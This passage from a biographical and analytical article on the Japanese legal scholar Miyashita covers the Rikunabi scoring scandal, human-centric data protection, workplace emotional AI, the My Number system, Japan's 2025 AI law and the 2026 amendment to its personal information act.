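Adequacy depends on enforcement as well as on legal texts. In "A tale of two privacies", an April 2016 chapter, Miyashita examined Japanese enforcement by contrasting the hard power of regulators with the soft power of social norms, a contrast he also drew in Brussels.

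A scandal in 2019 tested both. Rikunabi, a job-hunting website with about 820,000 student users for the 2020 recruiting year, used their browsing histories to predict how likely each was to turn down a job offer. It scored 74,878 people and supplied scores to 34 companies, which paid four to five million yen, according to Miyashita's 2019 presentation *Convention 108+* at the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation. Harnowo's *Data dojo* also reports that Rikunabi made such predictions without consent and sold them for up to five million yen.

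In August 2019 the PPC issued recommendations and instructions. It found, among other failures, that Rikunabi had not obtained consent from 7,983 users. The labour authorities also issued instructions, and warned that such a scheme might break employment law even with the students' consent. JIPDEC, which runs Japan's PrivacyMark certification, revoked the mark. Losing the mark is the strongest form of soft power, because it publicly damages a company's reputation. But none of the measures Miyashita listed was a fine, and he asked whether the official response was proportionate.

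### Human-centric data protection

Miyashita (2020) used this case to open his main article on the philosophy of data protection, "Human-centric Data Protection Laws and Policies: A Lesson from Japan". The article was published online in October 2020 and appeared in the April 2021 issue of *Computer Law & Security Review*. It examines human dignity in Convention 108+, the updated version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. In his reading, dignity forbids organisations to treat people as mere instruments when they process personal data, and requires them to put the person at the centre of every stage.

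Miyashita acknowledged that Japanese data protection law has no equivalent concept. In 2015 he had described the APPI as a charter of duties for companies rather than of rights for individuals. He found support for the concept in Japanese social norms and AI guidelines, including the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019). He recommended treating the convention's idea of dignity as a universal basis for data protection while leaving the laws local. He argued that the basic relationship between humans and machines is the same everywhere.

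Joining the convention could also help a country in an adequacy assessment, because the GDPR requires the Commission to consider the country's international commitments. In his 2019 presentation, Miyashita asked whether the convention might serve as a kind of conditional adequacy.

The appeal to social norms is the weakest part of this argument. Those norms did not stop Rikunabi, and Miyashita himself wrote in 2018 that artificial intelligence would not observe etiquette. The AI principles do not bind companies either, so they are another form of soft power.

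In February 2021 Iwanami Shoten published Miyashita's Japanese book *The Right of Privacy*, whose subtitle is the question of why personal information should be protected. In his work of those years, he answered that the law protects the person, not the data. A list of web pages a student has visited may have little value in itself, but it matters because an employer can use it to judge whether to offer the student a job. In a research report released the same month, Miyashita proposed using this idea to think about AI and biometric identification, and hoped that his English-language work would export Japanese legal ideas as well as import foreign ones.

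### Can the idea decide cases?

Critics could object that "human-centric" is too general to settle a dispute. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued similarly in 2003 that the concept of human dignity adds nothing in medical ethics to respect for persons and their autonomy. If Macklin is right, grounding "human-centric" in dignity does not make it more precise.

The Rikunabi case shows that the idea can change a judgement about who was wronged. The PPC singled out 7,983 people when it considered consent. If the wrong lies in using students as instruments, it extends to all 74,878 whom Rikunabi scored, including those who had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned advertising and content. The labour authorities' warning that consent might not be enough is consistent with this broader view.

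But the idea is not enough to answer most of the questions that Miyashita listed as unsolved, such as how much of the scoring logic a company must explain to a student, and whether Rikunabi was acting on its own account or only processing data for the employers. Two regulators could both put people first and still disagree, with one banning the scores and the other allowing them if students could see and challenge them.

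Governments with different policies can also adopt the phrase "human-centric". The EU and Japan promised in 2023 to promote a "human-centric approach" to the digital economy, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *EU and Japan conclude first review of their bilateral mutual adequacy arrangement*. Miyashita thought the United States shared the ideal, but he noted that its 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan restricts government demands for access to source code and algorithms, which could make a score like Rikunabi's harder to examine.

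The better defence is that a general principle justifies the specific rules used to decide cases. Convention 108+ gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and a right to know the reasoning behind the processing. The second right would let a student ask Rikunabi how it arrived at a score, even if a recruiter made the final decision. Miyashita listed both rights among the points of comparison between the convention and the APPI, which in 2019 had no general rules on profiling or automated decisions.

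## AI, state data systems and advisory roles

Rikunabi predicted what students would do from the web pages they had opened. Emotional AI infers what people feel from signals such as face, voice or body data, many of which they cannot control. Miyashita has written about these systems only with co-authors, so it is hard to tell which arguments are his.

### Emotional AI in cities

British and Japanese researchers studied emotional AI together from January 2020 to September 2023. Peter Mantello of Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University led the Japanese side and described the technology in his completion report in *Emotional AI in Cities* (Mantello, 2023). Sensors record a person's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure, skin response, tone of voice, eye movements or gait, and software estimates mood or stress from the readings. The Tokyo company Empath does this for callers and staff at call centres,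 and Honda has used cameras to gauge the mood inside a car.

Mantello's team identified several problems. People may not know that a device is reading their emotions. An employer could mark down a worker whose attitude seems wrong, which would pressure everyone to look cheerful. Most of the systems come from Western companies, which seldom adjust them for other cultures, even though people show emotion differently across cultures. The science is also uncertain, because researchers disagree about what emotions are.

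Better training data might stop a system from misreading Japanese faces, but it would not solve the problem of intrusion, because an accurate system would intrude more deeply than an inaccurate one. The team wanted to judge each use in its setting rather than reject the technology outright, since monitoring emotions at work may be invasive but a heart-rate sensor could save a firefighter's life. For governance, they recommended transparency, control over data, and privacy built into the design.

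Miyashita and ten others co-wrote a four-page chapter on the project (Bakir, Ghotbi and colleagues, 2022) in *Emotional AI in Cities*. It starts from the idea that "humancentric" relationships between people and technology are the key to living well with AI. This is close to the human-centric principle in his work on data protection, but the chapter is too short to develop it.

The project's main numerical evidence came from two national online surveys in Japan, one on emotional AI in general and one on its use in healthcare. A polling company collected at least 2,000 full responses for each, including at least 400 from each ten-year age group from the twenties to the sixties. The questionnaire had 94 questions in ten categories, mostly on a seven-point scale of agreement, and five more on age, income and other background. The equal groups made it easier to compare ages, but they do not match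 Japan's age distribution and leave out people over 70, who are likely to encounter emotional AI in care homes and hospitals.

Mantello's report credits Miyashita with two legal publications from 2020, on the EU–Japan adequacy decision and on human-centric data protection. He is not an author of the survey papers in the report, so he probably contributed the legal work. He was also an outside examiner of a related doctoral thesis on emotional AI in Japan, according to Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University's *Record of Doctoral Dissertation Screening* (2023).

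### Neurotechnology at work

Miyashita was the fourth of five authors on *Neurotechnology and emotional AI are creating a new kind of line manager* (Montgomery et al., 2024), published in December 2024 in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The article covers devices that read the brain as well as emotional AI. Headsets, earbuds and safety helmets can carry sensors, and their makers claim that these devices track attention and raise productivity.

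The authors worry most about workers' health. Someone who knows that a device is measuring their attention stays constantly on guard, which is stressful. They may also feel less competent and less in control, and talk less with colleagues. If they burn out, the employer can treat it as a personal failure without asking whether the monitoring caused it. The authors also fear that employers will penalise people whose thoughts or feelings do not fit the model. They think the algorithms' secrecy could damage relations between employers, workers and unions, and make workplaces feel less democratic and less safe.

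They cited a 2023 OECD survey of workers in finance and manufacturing. Most were positive about AI's effect on their work, but 57% supported a ban on AI that decides whom to dismiss, and 40% supported a ban on AI that decides whom to hire. Among those whose employers collected data automatically, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform.

This evidence supports concern about automated management more than concern about emotional AI. The survey covered AI in general, and much of the research the authors cited is about target-setting and time-tracking like that used at Uber and Amazon. They conceded that little is yet known about how neurotechnology and emotional AI affect workplaces.

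Their proposals are also general. They supported "neurorights", meaning basic rules to protect the brain and mind, and saw a need for legislation specific to neurotechnology. They doubted that a 2023 EU declaration on the subject would secure workers' privacy or their right to object to automated processing. They wanted psychologists to study how colleagues treat one another once such systems are in use, and employers to ask who decides what counts as well-being. The EU's much firmer AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That exception could cover the firefighter's sensor.

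Miyashita is also a member of Mantello's project on emotional AI in Japanese and German workplaces, which runs from fiscal 2023 to 2026, according to the grants database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII). The project concerns how far the ethics of AI should vary with culture. The comparison is also useful for law, because German employers have to follow the AI Act and Japanese employers do not. The database lists no results from the project under Miyashita's name.

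### My Number and the constitution

My Number gives each resident of Japan a twelve-digit number so that tax and social security offices can match records about the same person. Miyashita followed the system from the start, and Chuo University lists his articles on the new ID number law (August 2013) and on the independent commission appointed to supervise the numbers (February 2014). In 2016 that commission became the PPC, Japan's general data protection regulator.

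He wrote about My Number again in August 2023, in an eight-page article on its "philosophy" for the monthly *Sekai*. In October 2024 he wrote a four-page article for an Osaka medical journal on the My Number insurance card and "individual dignity" in medicine. The card is voluntary, but the government stopped issuing ordinary health insurance cards in December 2024, and people without a My Number card now use a separate certificate. Both titles present the system as a matter of principle and not only of security, but they do not show whether Miyashita wanted to abolish the card, limit it or run it differently.

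Since April 2023 he has belonged to a five-year project, based at Hosei University, that compares the concept of dignity in constitutions, bioethics laws and international human rights law.

Miyashita wrote the chapter "Digital Constitutionalism in Asia" for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*, which Oxford University Press published in December 2024. Digital constitutionalism would apply constitutional limits to private employers as well as the state. For a constitutional lawyer, state systems such as My Number are an easier case than a private employer's use of a brain-reading headset, because the constitution plainly binds the government.

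Miyashita returns here to the state action doctrine, which he wrote about as a doctoral student. A court could apply constitutional values to the headset by enforcing a constitutional right directly against the employer or by interpreting employment or tort law in light of that right, or it could leave the matter to the legislature. Direct enforcement gives workers the strongest claim but lets judges extend the constitution to any private dispute. A statute is more predictable but protects workers only if the legislature passes one.

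Miyashita's recent research has dealt largely with statutes. From fiscal 2023 to 2025 he led a project on freedom of expression and privacy on the internet. NII's keywords for the research he has led include digital constitutionalism, AI law, the EU's Digital Services Act and Germany's Network Enforcement Act. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and in 2024 it largely replaced the German law.

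### Japan's AI law

Miyashita published the article "AI and the Protection of Personal Information" in June 2023, when Japan still had no general law on AI. That November, someone from Mantello's project gave a conference talk on lessons from the EU debate for linking the AI Act with data protection law. The project's list does not name the speaker, but it was probably Miyashita, because the talk is listed among several entries that match his own record.

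Japan adopted a much lighter AI law than the EU's. The government promulgated its Act on AI research, development and use on 4 June 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. According to *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), a factsheet from Japan's AI Safety Institute, the law aims to promote innovation while dealing with risks, because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about it.

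The Act has 28 articles, but only one in substance addresses companies, and it has no penalties, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. Most of the practical guidance is outside the statute. In December 2025 the government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted guidelines that encourage developers and users to act responsibly on a voluntary basis, and in March 2026 the government updated its separate guidelines for business. In July 2026 the cabinet promised to constantly review the whole system, including the Act.

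The AI law therefore does not ban employers from using AI to read their workers' emotions. The APPI still applies if the data can identify the workers, so that law matters more for AI than its age suggests.

### The 2026 amendment to the APPI

The Diet amended the APPI on 10 July 2026. Under the rules that still applied in October 2026, a business generally needed consent to pass personal data to another company or to collect sensitive information, such as a medical history or criminal record. The amendment makes an exception for producing statistics, and counts some AI development as statistics.

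Once the exception takes effect, a company that trains a language model will be able to use it to collect sensitive information that is already public on the web. Two companies will also be able to use it to combine their customer records. A PPC secretariat paper of 1 October 2026 sets out the main conditions:

- The result must be a statistic or an AI model that no longer corresponds to particular individuals.
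- The companies must publish their names and describe what they are making.
- A company that supplies data and the company that receives it must agree in writing that the data is only for this purpose.
- The recipient may not use the data for anything else and, in general, may not pass it on.
- The companies must keep the data secure, prevent anyone from restoring the original data and delete what they no longer need.
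- A supplier may not hand over high-risk data that the project does not need if it could remove that data without technical difficulty.

The paper gives two reasons for the change. Companies increasingly want to analyse data that several of them hold, and a statistic that no longer corresponds to anyone is unlikely to harm an individual.

The administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga gave a more practical reason in the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). He said that a developer collecting text from the web can hardly avoid picking up sensitive information and cannot ask everyone concerned for consent, so the consent rule mainly holds back the most law-abiding companies.

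The first condition is the hardest to apply. An average age identifies nobody, but a language model may repeat a name and an illness from its training data. The PPC collected opinions on this before the bill, and its April 2025 summary shows wide disagreement. Some respondents thought nobody could completely remove personal information from a model, so a strict test would make the exception useless. Others feared generative AI would reveal private matters, or thought it too early to drop the consent requirement at all. One respondent objected to sharing named medical records without consent when doctors handle the same records so strictly in treatment.

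The Diet did not fully settle the disagreement. In May 2026 a lower house committee asked the government not to interpret the exception too narrowly. In July an upper house committee asked it to interpret the exception properly, protecting individuals as well as AI development, and to consider the risk that a model might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. In October the PPC was still working out the detailed rules, which will determine much of what the exception permits.

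Enforcement is the other weak point. Several people who gave opinions accepted looser consent rules only alongside stronger sanctions, including financial penalties and lawsuits by consumer groups. The amendment introduces a financial penalty, but Uga considered it narrow. The penalty takes away only unlawful gains, covers only large or serious cases, and does not apply to leaks caused by poor security. The government dropped group lawsuits after businesses objected. Uga regretted this because the PPC has only about 240 staff and cannot find every violation itself.

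He welcomed other parts of the amendment, which make it easier for the PPC to issue orders and add protection for facial data and for children under 16. The PPC issued only one emergency order in the Act's first twenty years. Even so, people will lose their say before a company uses their data, and will gain less in remedies afterwards than reformers wanted.

Miyashita is not known to have commented on the amendment or the 2025 AI law. Chuo University's list of his publications ends in December 2024, before either law passed. His earlier writing on consent and profiling does not establish what he thinks of them.

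### Takagi's argument

Hiromitsu Takagi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, has developed a detailed argument that the consent rules are too strict. He presented it to a government panel on data use in slides dated 21 January 2025, saying that the law overregulates both data use and generative AI.

Takagi thinks that data protection law exists to protect people from bad decisions based on data, and that it is separate from the right to privacy. In his view, a decision is fair only if the data behind it is accurate and relevant. Suppose a lender infers a customer's taste in music from their listening history and uses it to set their credit limit. Takagi considers that unfair even if musical taste does correlate with repayment, because there is no rational link between the two. He traced the idea to a 1973 American government report, which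 warned against "statistical stereotyping", the assumption that each person will behave as their group is predicted to.

On this theory, limits on sharing data exist only to prevent bad decisions. When the law guarantees that nobody will use the data to make decisions about individuals, as with statistics, companies may share it without consent. Takagi therefore regards Japan's general rule of consent for sharing as excessive, and suspects it came from the theory that people have a right to control their own information. He wants Japan to abandon that theory. He also thinks the rules should not cover text and images collected from the web to train generative AI, because nobody has organised them into records about particular people.

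But Takagi also wants some stronger regulation. He would write relevance into the Act, let people stop decisions that use irrelevant data, and have the PPC step in without waiting for individuals to complain. He thinks consent protects people poorly because ordinary consumers cannot judge the risks.

The lawyer Ryoji Mori, whose views Takagi discussed in the same slides, holds that people's involvement is an essential part of handling data properly. He thinks it is needed when one company passes data to another, even if the recipient only produces statistics. Takagi replied that Mori had given no reason for this. One possible reason is that once a person's data has gone to another company, that person depends on the company to keep its promise. The amendment addresses this concern with written agreements and duties on the recipient, which work only if someone checks that they are followed.

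Takagi's theory differs from Miyashita's on a basic point, though Takagi was not replying to him. In 2018 Miyashita objected to anyone drawing a person's portrait from data without permission, whereas Takagi sees the problem in the decision rather than the creation of the information. When a supermarket works out that a schoolgirl is pregnant, Miyashita can object as soon as the store makes the prediction, but Takagi's core test applies only once the store treats her differently because of it. Takagi regards an interest in refusing advertising as secondary.

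Takagi's approach works well for a credit limit or a Rikunabi score, where someone uses data to make a decision about a person. It is less convincing when a chatbot reveals someone's illness to a stranger, which can hurt that person without any organisation making a decision about them. His test of relevance would also require a regulator to say which correlations are rational, which is difficult when a machine has found the pattern and nobody can explain it.

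### Advisory roles and invited talks

There is no record of Miyashita holding an advisory appointment with a named body, role and dates after he left the Cabinet Office. This is weak evidence that he held none, because Chuo University's record, which covers degrees, publications and research grants, has no section for committee work.

The PPC is not known to have consulted Miyashita individually on the 2026 amendment. Its secretariat interviewed eleven experts in late 2024, including Takagi and Mori, but its February 2025 paper does not name him among them. He was also not one of the eight experts who had submitted opinions by 16 April 2025. Neither list covers other government bodies or earlier hearings.

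Miyashita's research for campaign groups on the EU–Japan adequacy decision is the closest he has come to advisory work, though it was not a public appointment. In 2023 he also helped translate a handbook on data protection in humanitarian work for the International Committee of the Red Cross's delegation in Japan.

His talks are much better documented. NII lists fifteen between 2015 and 2023, more than half of them in 2015, when Japan was reforming the APPI. That year he spoke in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, London, Amsterdam, Vancouver and Seoul. He was a panellist at the international conference of privacy commissioners in 2017, and he spoke on a panel and chaired at a conference on computers, privacy and data protection in 2019. In October 2023 he spoke in Seoul on "data free flow with trust", the Japanese government's slogan for moving data across borders while protecting it. These invitations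 show that organisers abroad wanted him to explain Japanese law, but speaking on panels did not make him an adviser to the governments and regulators whose officials attended.
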